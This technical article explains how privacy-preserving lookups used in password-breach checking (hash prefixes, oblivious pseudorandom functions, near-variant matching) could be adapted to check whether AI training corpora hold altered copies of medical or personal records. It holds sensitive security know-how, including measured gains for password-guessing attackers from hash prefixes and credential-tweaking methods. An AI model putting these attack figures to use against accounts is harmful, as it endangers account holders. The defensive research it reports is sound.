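# Checking AI Training Data for Near-Copies of Personal Records Without Exposing the Records or the Data

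## What the audit must find and who may see what

Developers train large language models on collections of billions of documents, most of them copied from the public web. These training corpora contain personal records that someone leaked or posted by mistake, and a model can memorise such a record and reproduce it later. A near-copy audit checks whether a corpus contains a particular record, or a slightly altered version of it, without showing the record to the company that has the corpus or the corpus to whoever is asking. Such an audit can combine two existing techniques. Password checkers compare a password with lists of leaked ones while revealing only a fragment of its hash, and engineers who clean training data use a different kind of hash to find near-duplicate documents. No known deployed system combines the two for training corpora.

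Suppose a hospital learns that intruders copied some of its discharge letters and posted them on a forum. One letter gives a patient's name, date of birth, diagnosis and medication. Other sites have reposted it, one without the letterhead and line breaks and another with a different discharge date. The hospital wants to know whether any version is in an AI developer's corpus, so that it can ask for removal and warn the patient. Sending the letter to the developer would disclose a medical record to a company that may never have had it. The developer will not hand over its corpus, which is commercially valuable and full of other people's data.

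The developer here is the corpus holder, the organisation that has the training data. The hospital is the record owner, the person or body that has the sensitive record. A patient or a breach-notification service could also take that role. An auditor is a third party that wants the answer, such as a regulator or a research group. It should not hold the corpus and ideally should not hold the records either. Both reposts of the letter are near-copies, meaning texts that match the record except for small changes such as edits, reformatting or truncation.

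The database in the audit can be either the corpus or a registry of sensitive records. In the corpus placement, the corpus holder builds an index of its documents, and the record owner or the auditor sends a query for each record. In the registry placement, the corpus holder sends a query for each of its documents to the registry, which might be run by an association of hospitals. Password checking uses the registry placement, since a server holds the list of leaked passwords and the user asks about one password.

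A hospital with 5,000 leaked letters needs 5,000 queries in the corpus placement, while a corpus holder with ten billion documents needs ten billion in the registry placement, though it can run them as part of its ordinary cleaning before training. The registry also gathers many people's most sensitive records in one place, which makes it a target for theft. The corpus holder receives the registry's answers, and the hospital depends on it to pass them on, whereas in the corpus placement the hospital gets its answer directly. Under either arrangement, the corpus holder chooses which documents take part, and proving that the search was done honestly is a separate problem.

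### Personal records in public training data

In June 2026 Truffle Security, which makes the secret-scanning tool TruffleHog, published the results of scanning every public dataset on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reported that the scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 distinct live credentials in 6,003 datasets. A credential is a password, key or token that opens an account, and it is live if the service still accepts it. The credentials included 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects and 8,594 working database logins. Many of the databases looked like tutorials and side projects, and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. But one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, covering about 3.7% of the world's population by Ayrey's estimate.

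The scan found a live Amazon Web Services key, tied to a Brazilian lending company, in code that someone had pasted into a chatbot. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, included the exchange. Other datasets then copied it about 18 times, so deleting the original would have left those copies in place.

But credentials are unusually easy to count because they have recognisable formats and a scanner can confirm a find by trying to log in with it. A discharge letter has no such format and nothing to log in to, so the scan is good evidence that many credentials reach training data but little evidence of how many medical letters do.

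The closest evidence on personal documents comes from images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2022. The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of it (12.8 million samples), extracted the text visible in the images, and ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal information, on that text and the captions. Presidio flagged about 4,100 government identifiers in the captions and 2,800 in the extracted text. Many of these flags were false, because the tool mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers. When the researchers inspected flagged images by eye, they found real credit cards, driving licences, social security numbers, passports and birth certificates. They gave no verified total for identity documents.

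Their count of résumés is much more reliable. A keyword search returned 3,770 samples, and 3,634 of the images could still be downloaded. Removing illegible and obviously fake documents left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news item with the same name shared at least three details with it, such as job title, city or graduation year. That left 168, from which they estimated that the full dataset holds between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people with a public presence. Even the lower figure is conservative, because the keywords miss some résumés and many people have no public profile to match. Some of the 168 résumés listed a disability, a criminal record or children's birth dates, and 20 appeared on more than one image host.

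The hospital's predicament also has a precedent, described by Hong and colleagues. A person found their own leaked medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that overlaps heavily with CommonPool, and asked for their removal. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. LAION's curators had offered an open search tool so that people could look for their own content, but strangers could use it to look for other people's content too. Opening a corpus to everyone so that people can check for their own records creates this problem.

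Both audits were possible because the data was public. Ayrey's scanner could read every file, and Hong and colleagues could look at the pictures. Both audits also searched for general patterns rather than a particular person's record, and such searches miss whatever does not fit the patterns. The CommonPool audit, for instance, was mostly limited to English. A record owner knows exactly which text to look for but cannot search a closed corpus.

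### What outsiders can learn about a closed corpus

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name the large public datasets a provider used, describe its other sources, and list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, with a lower requirement for small companies. The required detail is limited to protect trade secrets. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that providers need not disclose the specific data and works they used (point 16), and that the AI Office, which enforces the rule, will not check whether specific content went into training (point 26). The notice recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped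 protected works from a given domain. At most, our hospital could learn that the developer had scraped the forum. An obscure site that hosted a repost would probably fall outside the top 10%.

Even the summaries have been slow to appear. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, and the first formal requests to providers followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, which grew out of the January search, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still lacked one. Detail has improved little as the number of summaries has grown. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*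 (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) evaluated 38 of the 39 summaries its researchers had found and reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers cited Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without giving the version, so nobody could work out which pages they had used.

People can also ask a company directly what it holds about them, and privacy laws in Europe and California give them a right to know. In *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, Jaiyesimi and Wang describe requests that researchers in California sent to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The replies gave little information, and none addressed the request for training data.

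In DPC (2026), a decision of Ireland's Data Protection Commission on a complaint about an access request, the company explained that its training data is unstructured and does not link information to particular identities. It said it could search the data for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address. That may be enough for some people, but the person has to supply the identifier, and searching for an exact string is a poor way to find altered copies of a letter. The hospital could search for the patient's name, but it would then be telling the developer whose records had leaked.

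### Why asking the model is not enough

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, without examining the corpus. The usual method is to measure the probability the model assigns to the text. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on, but they also assign high probability to ordinary text, so a test has to separate the two effects.

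Early results overstated how well a model's training texts could be identified. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that one well-regarded method had been detecting the age of the writing. The method had scored close to 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, on a test that took known training texts from older Wikipedia articles and unseen texts from newer ones. When the researchers used seen and unseen Wikipedia text from the same period, the score fell to about 0.5. They then replaced the older articles in the original test with equally old texts on which the model had never trained, and the method again scored 0.7.

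Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their reference was the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents, and was therefore a better reference than any real investigator would have.

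When the threshold was set so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents (false positives), it found 3.8% of the documents inserted once (its recall). A refined score and a separate threshold for each type of source raised recall to 31.4%. Methods that used no reference model performed close to chance.

Suppose the hospital tests 10,000 letters, 100 of which were in the training data. At the basic figure of 3.8% recall, the test finds about 4 of the 100. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags 99 of the other 9,900. The hospital would have about 103 flagged letters and no way to tell which 4 patients to warn.

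The test works better on repeated documents and on collections. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers several times, the test began to catch most of them at between four and eight copies, so it might detect a widely mirrored letter even though it would miss a single copy. For a collection, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A hospital that had a close reference model and comparable letters that had never leaked might therefore establish that a model had trained on its letters as a group, but it still would not know whose letters were included. The experiment covers one fairly small model, and larger ones may behave differently, but it leaves little reason to rely on the model's behaviour when the question concerns a single patient, so someone has to search the corpus instead.

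### Hashes, guessable records and the two privacy goals

The hospital could search for the letter without showing it by sending the corpus holder a hash of it. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string. The same text always gives the same string, nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards, and changing one character gives a completely different string. The corpus holder could hash all its documents and look for the hospital's hash among the results.

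This fails for the reposted letter, because the changed date alone produces an unrelated hash. It can also fail to protect the letter, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the results, even though nobody can reverse the function. A US social security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion values, and a single modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Specialists call an identifier low-entropy if it has few enough plausible values for someone to try them all. Phone numbers and dates of birth are also low-entropy.

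A whole letter is usually safer, but hospital letters follow templates. A corpus holder might already have the template and the patient's details, and lack only the discharge date and the diagnosis. With 365 possible dates and 1,000 plausible diagnoses, there are 365,000 candidate letters, which a computer can try almost instantly. How guessable a record is depends on what the corpus holder already has, which the hospital may not know.

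Templates can also cause false positives. To catch altered copies, the audit has to accept some difference between two texts, and accepting more difference raises both recall and false positives. Two patients' letters from the same ward may share nearly all their wording, so a test loose enough to find the reposted letter may also flag a different patient's. In a corpus of 12.8 billion documents, the size of CommonPool, even a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 12,800 wrong matches for each query.

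The audit therefore has two privacy goals. First, the corpus holder should learn as little as possible about the record from the query, even by guessing, and an auditor who sends the query should not need to read the record. Second, the person asking should learn whether the corpus contains a near-copy of that record, and nothing about the other documents. A wrong match on another patient's letter already violates the second goal slightly, and someone with unlimited queries can violate it badly by submitting guesses about people whose records they never had. The goals also conflict, because a corpus holder that cannot see the queries has trouble telling a hospital checking its own letters from a stranger searching for someone else's. In the registry placement the exposure is reversed, because the corpus holder's queries can reveal its documents and the registry's answers can reveal the records.

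## Checking an exact record by revealing only part of its hash

A full hash reveals a guessable record, but its first few characters reveal less. Have I Been Pwned, a free service run by the security researcher Troy Hunt, uses this to tell people whether a password has appeared in a data breach. Its lookup finds only exact matches, so it misses a leaked password if someone has added an exclamation mark to it. The lookup is still a good starting point for the audit because it works at a very large scale and researchers have measured what it reveals.

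### How the password lookup works

Junade Ali, then an engineer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, designed the lookup in 2018. Ali, in *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity*, used the password "test" as an example:

1. The user's device computes the SHA-1 hash of the password, which is a string of 40 hexadecimal characters: a94a8fe5ccb19ba61c4c0873d391e987982fbbd3.
2. The device sends the first five characters, a94a8, to the server. Each character carries four bits, so this hash prefix is 20 bits long.
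3. The server finds every leaked password whose hash begins with a94a8. It returns the other 35 characters of each hash and the number of times the password has appeared in breaches. These entries form a bucket, a group that shares a short identifier.
4. The device looks for the rest of its own hash in the list. If it is there, the password has leaked.

The last step happens on the user's device, so the server does not learn whether there was a match. But buckets differ in size, so an eavesdropper who sees only the size of an encrypted response might work out which bucket it contains. According to Have I Been Pwned's *API Documentation*, a client can ask the server to pad the response with dummy entries to prevent this.

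*Pwned Passwords* currently receives more than 18 billion requests a month, or about 7,000 a second, according to its page on Have I Been Pwned. There are only 16^5 = 1,048,576 possible queries, so Cloudflare can keep copies of the answers on servers around the world, and it serves over 99.9% of requests from those copies.

If a database has N entries and the prefix is l bits long, the average bucket holds N/2^l entries. In 2018 the service had about 501 million passwords, which gives 478 per bucket. Ali reported the same average, with a smallest bucket of 381 and a largest of 584. In November 2025, Hunt reported in *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* that 625 million new passwords had enlarged the buckets by about 50% and increased the typical response from 26 to 40 kilobytes. Those figures imply a total of roughly 1.9 billion passwords, or about 1,800 per bucket.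 The FBI supplied another 46 million new passwords the next month (Hunt, *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI*). A further 124 million came in June 2026 from malware that steals passwords from infected computers (Ofonagoro, 2026, *124M Passwords Exposed as Infostealer Malware Hits Millions of Devices*), though some of those may already have been in the database.

A longer prefix makes the bucket smaller and quicker to download, but it also reveals more of the hash to the server. Have I Been Pwned has more email addresses than passwords, so its email lookup uses a six-character prefix (24 bits) to keep the responses small.

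### Why a large bucket can be weak protection

The argument that the lookup is private relies on k-anonymity, which means that a query or record cannot be told apart from at least k-1 others. Everyone who checks a password in the same bucket sends the same five hash characters, so with 1,800 leaked passwords in the bucket, k appears to be at least 1,800.

The size of the bucket matters less than what the server already knows. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees checks one of their addresses. The server can recognise the company from its subscription key, and work addresses are often easy to find or guess. There are 16.8 million possible six-character prefixes, so the chance that any of the other 9,999 employees shares the one in the query is about 0.06%. A server with the staff list could identify the address almost every time. Hunt wrote in *HIBP Mega Update* that the six characters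 from an email address are "completely useless in identifying which address was actually searched for", which is a fair description if the server has no idea whose address it might be.

Some members of a bucket may also be far more likely than others. Suppose that 9,000 people use one of the 1,800 passwords in a bucket and one person uses each of the others. If one of these 10,799 people sends a query, there is an 83% chance that it concerns the popular password. Ali acknowledged this weakness in 2018 and strongly advised against storing the queries. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues set a stricter standard for a similar service they designed at Google, described in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (2019). They wanted more than 50,000 possible credentials behind each query, all roughly equally likely and with many different usernames and passwords.

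A growing database does not make a query more private either. The average bucket has nearly quadrupled in size since 2018, but the server still receives 20 bits of each password's hash, which rule out all but about one in a million of the passwords it might guess.

A hash prefix can identify a person even when every possible value is equally likely. There are 10^9 possible nine-digit identity numbers, so a 20-bit prefix narrows them to 10^9/2^20, or about 954, however many entries the database holds. But if the corpus holder has a list of 100,000 customers with their identity numbers, only about 0.1 other customers on average will share the prefix. When the query concerns a customer, the prefix therefore matches that customer alone about 91% of the time. A 10-bit prefix would leave nearly a million possible numbers and about 98 customers, but it would make every response 1,024 times as large.

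### How much the prefix helps an attacker

In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) measured how much the prefix helps someone guess a password. They assume an attacker who runs the lookup server or has taken it over. The attacker follows the protocol correctly but uses what they see to try to log in to the user's account on another website. They know the username and have q guesses before the website locks the account.

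They compared two guessing games. In one, the attacker knows only the username. In the other it also knows which bucket the user asked for. The security loss is the difference between the best possible success rates in the two games. For users with no known leaked password, Li and colleagues proved an upper limit on what the bucket can add:

success with the bucket in q guesses ≤ success without it in q × B guesses,

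where B is the number of buckets. The attacker can go down a list of likely passwords, hash each one and skip those with the wrong prefix. With about a million buckets it skips nearly everything, so 10 real guesses can take it through as many as 10 million entries on the list. The proof assumes that a username tells the attacker nothing about the password.

To see how close real passwords come to this limit, the researchers used 1.32 billion leaked username and password pairs. They set aside 1% as test accounts and gave the rest to the simulated server and attacker. The attacker guessed from a list of 436 million leaked passwords, the most common first, followed by 500 million that a statistical model had generated. If a user had other passwords in the leaked data, the attacker tried those and small variations on them first. The researchers ran each test five times on samples of 5,000 accounts.

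| What the attacker knows | Average bucket size | No known leak, 1 guess | No known leak, 10 guesses | No known leak, 1,000 guesses | Known leak, 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username only | – | 0.7% | 1.5% | 5.8% | 55.7% |
| Username and 12-bit prefix | 105,642 | 8.2% | 17.5% | 44.4% | 72.3% |
| Username and 16-bit prefix | 6,602 | 17.9% | 33.4% | 59.7% | 78.2% |
| Username and 20-bit prefix | 413 | 32.9% | 49.5% | 71.1% | 82.9% |

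Have I Been Pwned uses the 20-bit prefix. For users with no known leak, seeing the prefix raised the attacker's success within 1,000 guesses from 5.8% to 71.1%, a 12-fold increase. For users with a known leak, it rose from 55.7% to 82.9%. The proportional increase was smaller because people reuse passwords, so the attacker could already break into more than half of those accounts.

The attacker's list had about 936 million entries, or roughly 900 for each 20-bit prefix. With 1,000 guesses, the attacker could try every entry for a prefix, so it failed mainly when the password was not on its list. The results for the 12-bit prefix suggest that bigger buckets would not fix the problem. Each bucket held more than 100,000 leaked passwords, but the attacker still got into 44.4% of the accounts because so many people choose from the same few passwords.

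These figures depend on the attacker knowing whose query it sees. Li and colleagues assumed this to be cautious, and it will not always hold. If a website checks passwords on behalf of all its users, the server sees everyone's queries coming from one source. If users' browsers send the queries directly, their internet addresses or the timing of their requests may identify them. The attacker also needs enough login attempts. Many websites lock an account after about ten wrong passwords, but ten guesses were enough to break into 49.5% of the accounts with no known leak, compared with 1.5% without the prefix.

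This assumption is easier to satisfy in the near-copy audit, because a hospital that queries a corpus holder would normally have to identify itself. The corpus holder can then guess that the query concerns one of the hospital's patients.

### Buckets that reveal less

Li and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce the leak. One, called frequency-smoothing buckets, puts popular passwords in many buckets and rare ones in few. The user's device picks at random one of the buckets that contain its password. If one password is 1,000 times as common as another, it goes into 1,000 times as many buckets. People search for it more often, but their queries are spread over more buckets, so someone who sees a query for a bucket that contains both passwords has no reason to think the common one is more likely.

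The most common passwords would need more buckets than exist, so the server puts a fixed number of them into every bucket. An attacker would try these first whether or not it knew the bucket. If the server puts the 100 most common passwords in every bucket and estimates password popularity correctly, an attacker with up to 100 guesses gains nothing from knowing the bucket. With 1,000 guesses, the simulated attacker got into 8.0% of accounts with no known leak when it knew the bucket, compared with 5.8% when it didn't.

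The protection can fail abruptly when the attacker has more guesses than the designers expected. In a version that put only the top 10 passwords in every bucket, an attacker with 1,000 guesses succeeded 70.8% of the time, almost as often as against Have I Been Pwned. The average bucket held only 852 leaked passwords, so the attacker could try them all. The server can also compare buckets if a device chooses a new random one each time it checks the same password, but the device can prevent this by remembering its first choice.

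Frequency smoothing needs a good estimate of how common each value is. Leaked lists provide one for passwords, but nobody has a comparable estimate for discharge letters. Smoothing also doesn't help with identity numbers, because they are all equally common already.

The other proposal, which Li and colleagues called identifier-based bucketing, is to choose the bucket by hashing the username alone. This works for services that check a username and password together, such as Google Password Checkup, which Google released as a Chrome extension in February 2019. Its first version hashed the username and password together and sent a 16-bit prefix of the result, so an attacker who knew the username could test passwords against that prefix, as with Have I Been Pwned. Thomas and colleagues came up with identifier-based bucketing independently and said that Google planned to adopt it.

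If the username and password are independent, the bucket then reveals nothing about the password, because an attacker who knows the username can work out the bucket without seeing the query. In real accounts, the two are only approximately independent. Li and colleagues found that in a sample of 100,000 leaked pairs, 1.2% of passwords were identical to the username. Even for those accounts, knowing the bucket adds nothing, since anyone who knows the username can already try it as the password.

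They built versions of all four designs on the same cloud service and compared them. The table gives the increase in guessing success for an attacker with 1,000 guesses against users with no known leak.

| Design | What determines the bucket | Data per query | Time per query | Increase in guessing success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have I Been Pwned | 20-bit prefix of the password's hash | 32 KB | 220 ms | 12-fold |
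| Frequency smoothing (top 100 passwords in every bucket) | Password and its estimated popularity | 558 KB | 527 ms | 2-fold |
| Google Password Checkup, first version | 16-bit prefix of the hash of username and password | 1,066 KB | 489 ms | 10-fold |
| Identifier-based | 16-bit prefix of the username's hash | 1,066 KB | 517 ms | None |

The 2-fold figure for frequency smoothing is rounded up, since the increase from 5.8% to 8.0% is about 1.4-fold. The identifier-based design eliminated the password leak in Google's first version and added 28 milliseconds but no extra data. However, it reveals more about the username. Thomas and colleagues estimated that about 60,000 of the world's usernames would share each prefix, while between 357,000 and 476,000 combinations of username and password had shared each one in the first version. A server can also compute the hashes of all known usernames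 in advance and look up the prefix when a query arrives.

The design also requires the server to store usernames and passwords together. Have I Been Pwned keeps them apart because, as Hunt explained, anyone who stole a database of billions of matched pairs could use it to break into people's accounts. The service therefore cannot offer identifier-based buckets without taking on that risk.

### Hiding the value inside the bucket

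The lookups so far protect the query, but the response needs protection too. Have I Been Pwned sends the user the hashes of about 1,800 other passwords, which the user can try to crack by hashing guesses. The service accepts this because the passwords have already leaked, and it lets anyone download the whole collection. A registry of identity numbers could not safely send hashes this way, because a user could hash every possible number and see which ones match the hashes in the response.

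Google Password Checkup avoids this with an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). This protocol lets a client get a keyed hash of its input without revealing the input to the server that holds the key. A keyed hash depends on a secret key as well as the text, so nobody can compute it without the key.

In Google's version, a function H turns the username and password, written x, into a point on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a mathematical structure in which it is easy to raise a point to a power but, for large enough curves, impractical to work out which power someone used. The server has a secret key b and stores H(x)^b for every leaked pair. The exchange then goes as follows:

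1. The client chooses a new random number a and sends H(x)^a. This is called blinding.
2. The server raises what it receives to the power b and returns the result, H(x)^(ab), along with the bucket.
3. The client removes its random number (unblinding) by raising the result to the power 1/a, which gives (H(x)^(ab))^(1/a) = H(x)^b.
4. The client looks for H(x)^b in the bucket.

As an example with small numbers, suppose that all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23, and that H(x) = 4. The client chooses a = 3 and computes 4^3 = 64, which leaves 18, so it sends 18. The server's key is b = 5, so it returns 3, the remainder of 18^5. Powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps, so raising to the 4th power undoes raising to the 3rd, because 3 × 4 = 12 is one more than 11. The client computes 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12. The server's stored value is 4^5 = 1,024, which also leaves 12, so the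 client has found a match.

The server sees only H(x)^a. Because the client chose a at random, every possible input could have produced that value with the same probability, so the server cannot test guesses against it, even if x is a nine-digit number. The client learns H(x)^b for its own x, but without the key, the other values in the bucket look random to it. To test another guess, it must send another query, which the server can count or refuse. Google also used Argon2, a deliberately slow hash function that took about 0.7 seconds per guess on an ordinary processor. These protections assume that both sides follow the protocol and that a standard problem about elliptic curves is as hard as cryptographers believe.

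The OPRF is fast enough for everyday use. In Li and colleagues' implementation, the server's calculation took 6 milliseconds per query. Nearly 670,000 people used Google's extension in its first month, and it found breached credentials in 1.5% of 21 million logins.

But the client still has to tell the server which bucket it wants, and blinding does not hide that. The first version of Google Password Checkup blinded the full value, but the simulated attacker still gained a 10-fold advantage, all of it from the unblinded prefix. Without buckets, the server would have to send the client the entire database. At the 29 bytes per entry that Thomas and colleagues used, their 3.36 billion credentials would take about 97 gigabytes per download. Private information retrieval can also hide the choice of bucket, but it uses more computing resources.

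### Choosing a bucket for a medical record

The bucket should therefore depend on something unrelated to the secret. In the earlier example, the corpus holder has narrowed the hospital's letter down to 365,000 candidates. If the hospital sent a 20-bit prefix of the letter's hash (five hexadecimal characters), only about 0.35 wrong candidates would share it on average. The true letter would have a 70% chance of being the only match, in which case the corpus holder would learn the diagnosis. Adding an OPRF would not prevent this if the hospital still sent the prefix.

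If the patient's name determined the bucket instead, the query would reveal nothing about the diagnosis to a corpus holder that already knew whose letter it was. But it could reveal whose letter had leaked, which the hospital also wants to hide. In Google's design, the username determines the bucket, and revealing some information about it is reasonable if that protects the password. For a medical record, the fact that a particular person was a patient may be as sensitive as anything in the letter.

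The hospital's name would be a safer choice, because the corpus holder probably knows it already from who is asking, and every patient's letter from that hospital would lead to the same query. But both sides have to be able to work out the bucket from the text they hold. One of the reposted letters has lost its letterhead, and if nothing else in it names the hospital, the corpus holder would file it in a different bucket and the lookup would miss it. A large hospital's bucket could also be too big to send. The attribute has to reveal little about the patient, divide the corpus into manageable groups and stay the same when someone alters the letter.

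## Checking near-variants of a password

If a breach exposes the password "yhTgi456" and its owner replaces it with "yhTgi4567", Have I Been Pwned and Google Password Checkup would not flag the new password, because the two have unrelated hashes. Attackers exploit this habit through credential tweaking, in which they try small changes to someone's leaked password on that person's other accounts. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites research in which 21% to 33% of users slightly modified an existing password when they needed a new one.

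*Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes a lookup service, MIGP, that also catches passwords similar to a leaked one. MIGP is close to what the hospital needs because it finds inexact matches without showing the server the text. But it works by listing a password's likely changes in advance, which would be impractical for a letter.

### How MIGP finds a similar password

The server generates n variants of each leaked password and stores them alongside the original. The client can also generate m variants of the password it wants to check and look up each one. Every comparison is still exact, so MIGP can reuse the OPRF and the username-based buckets described above, with the same protection for the password.

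Each entry combines a username with a password, so a variant of one person's password cannot match someone else's. This reduces false alarms, which Pal and colleagues estimated at a rate of 29% for a service that checked passwords alone.

The server marks each variant by flipping the last bit of its keyed hash. If the hash ends in 0110, for instance, the server stores a value that ends in 0111. The client then gets one of three results:

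- **Match:** the hash of the client's password is in the bucket, so that exact password has leaked.
- **Similar:** the hash of the client's password is there with its last bit flipped, or the hash of one of the client's own variants is there in either form.
- **None:** the bucket contains none of these values.

If the server and the client both generate variants, they can find a match even when neither list contains the other side's password. Cloudflare's *Privacy-Preserving Compromised Credential Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who changes "amazon20$" to "amazon21$" after a year. If one of the rules is to delete the last two characters, the server derives "amazon2" from the leaked password and the client derives it from the new one, so the client finds it in the bucket. With 10 variants on each side, the lookup covers up to 100 such two-step changes, but the server stores only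 10 extra entries per password.

The client can also tailor its variants to the user, for example by basing them on the user's other passwords. But the server receives only blinded values and cannot check that they are real variants, so a malicious client could submit unrelated guesses instead.

Pal and colleagues also considered measuring similarity directly. A neural network can turn each password into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar passwords get similar lists. Sending the embedding to the server could reveal the password, so the two sides would need a cryptographic protocol that compares embeddings without revealing them. The researchers' prototype took 16 seconds to compare one password with 10,000 entries, not counting network delays, while looking up listed variants took less than a second.

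### Choosing which variants to list

A short list has to start with the changes people are most likely to make. Pal and colleagues compared three ways of ranking them:

- **Hand-made rules.** Das and colleagues had published a set of common changes in 2014, such as deleting the last character or adding a 3 to a password that ends in 2. Pal and colleagues reordered these by how often people in the leaked data made each change.
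- **A neural model.** Pass2path, which Pal and other researchers had published in 2019 as a way to attack accounts, takes a password and predicts the edits its owner is likely to make.
- **Weighted edits.** The researchers took pairs of passwords belonging to the same user and worked out the shortest series of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. They ranked each series by the number of pairs it explained. To generate variants, the program goes down this ranking and skips any series that does not fit the password.

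The researchers tested the methods on 1.14 billion username and password pairs belonging to 908 million users, taken from public breaches. They treated 80% of the pairs as leaked and the other 20% as passwords people currently use. The service had half of the leaked data, while the simulated attacker had all of it.

The researchers then paired leaked passwords with the same users' current ones. They called a pair vulnerable if pass2path could guess the current password from the leaked one within 1,000 attempts, and safe otherwise. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 vulnerable pairs that each method flagged and, in brackets, the percentage of 10,000 safe pairs it flagged (false alarms).

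| Method | 10 variants on one side | 100 variants on one side | 10 variants on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made rules, original order | 33.2% (0.6%) | 46.9% (2.2%) | – |
| Hand-made rules, reordered | 52.6% (0.0%) | 63.5% (0.2%) | 89.9% (2.9%) |
| Neural model | 46.4% (0.0%) | 69.0% (0.1%) | – |
| Weighted edits | 49.6% (0.0%) | 69.3% (0.1%) | 75.2% (2.2%) |

The reordered rules beat the neural model with 10 variants, and weighted edits matched it with 100. This surprised the researchers, but a few simple changes account for most of what a short list can catch, and a fixed rule captures these as well as a neural network does. Of the matches from the top rules, 27.7% came from deleting the last character, 20.6% from changing the case of the first letter, 15.2% from deleting the last two characters, and 13.4% from adding a 1 to the end.

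The network is better at rarer changes, such as "thingsome" to "thing.some", which fit only in longer lists. With 1,000 variants, it was 4% ahead of weighted edits, but it took about 4.5 times as long to generate them, even with a graphics card.

Whether a near-variant is caught can also depend on which password the rules are applied to. The top 10 hand-made rules include adding a 0 or a 1 to the end of a password, but not a 7, so a server that stored only those 10 variants of "yhTgi456" would miss "yhTgi4567". A client applying the same rules to "yhTgi4567" would catch the match by deleting the last character.

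Using 10 variants on each side caught more vulnerable pairs than using 100 on the server alone, but it raised more false alarms. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 9,141 were vulnerable. At that rate, the two-sided lookup would flag about 8,200 vulnerable pairs and 2,600 safe ones, so roughly a quarter of its warnings would be false alarms. A server with 100 weighted-edit variants would flag about 6,300 vulnerable pairs and only 90 safe ones.

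A false alarm leads the user, at worst, to change a password unnecessarily, but it could lead the hospital to warn a patient whose letter never leaked.

### How much it reduces attacks

To measure the effect on attackers, Pal and colleagues sampled 10,000 users who had a leaked password and whose current password the service did not flag. This simulates a world where everyone who received a warning changed their password. The attacker used pass2path, knew how the service worked and skipped any guess that the service would have flagged. The table shows how many accounts the attacker broke into.

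| Service | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 10.1% | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| 10 variants on one side | 2.8% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 100 variants on one side | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 variants on each side | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

With variants on both sides, an attacker's success rate fell by 94% with 10 guesses and by 91% with 1,000. The paper's abstract, however, gives 94% for 1,000 guesses.

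The real benefit would be smaller, because many people keep using leaked passwords. Radwan and Zejnilovic's *Password reuse is rampant* found that 41% of successful human logins between September and November 2024 used a password that appears in known breaches. The study covered websites on the free plan of Cloudflare, which helped to build MIGP.

Attacks have also improved since the experiment. With 100 guesses each, Li and Wang's guessing model succeeded 55% more often on average than five earlier ones, including pass2path. It can also guess changes such as "Shark0301" to "Bear11", where both passwords contain an animal but share few characters. A list of small edits would miss these. *PointerGuess* (Xiu and Wang, 2024) suggests that MIGP could generate variants with the paper's own guessing model, but does not measure how much this would help.

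### Storage and speed

An exact-match service needs about 15 gigabytes to store the keyed hashes of all 1.14 billion pairs. Adding 100 variants of each password increases this to 1.67 terabytes. With a 16-bit username prefix, the average bucket would contain 1.75 million entries, or about 28 megabytes at 16 bytes per entry. A 20-bit prefix reduces that to about 109,000 entries and 1.75 megabytes, but it reveals four more bits of the username's hash.

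The server can save space by leaving out the 10,000 most common passwords and their variants, which people should avoid whether or not they have leaked. This reduced storage by 18%, to 1.36 terabytes. A query with 100 variants on the server and a 20-bit prefix then took about half a second, compared with an eighth of a second for an exact-match lookup.

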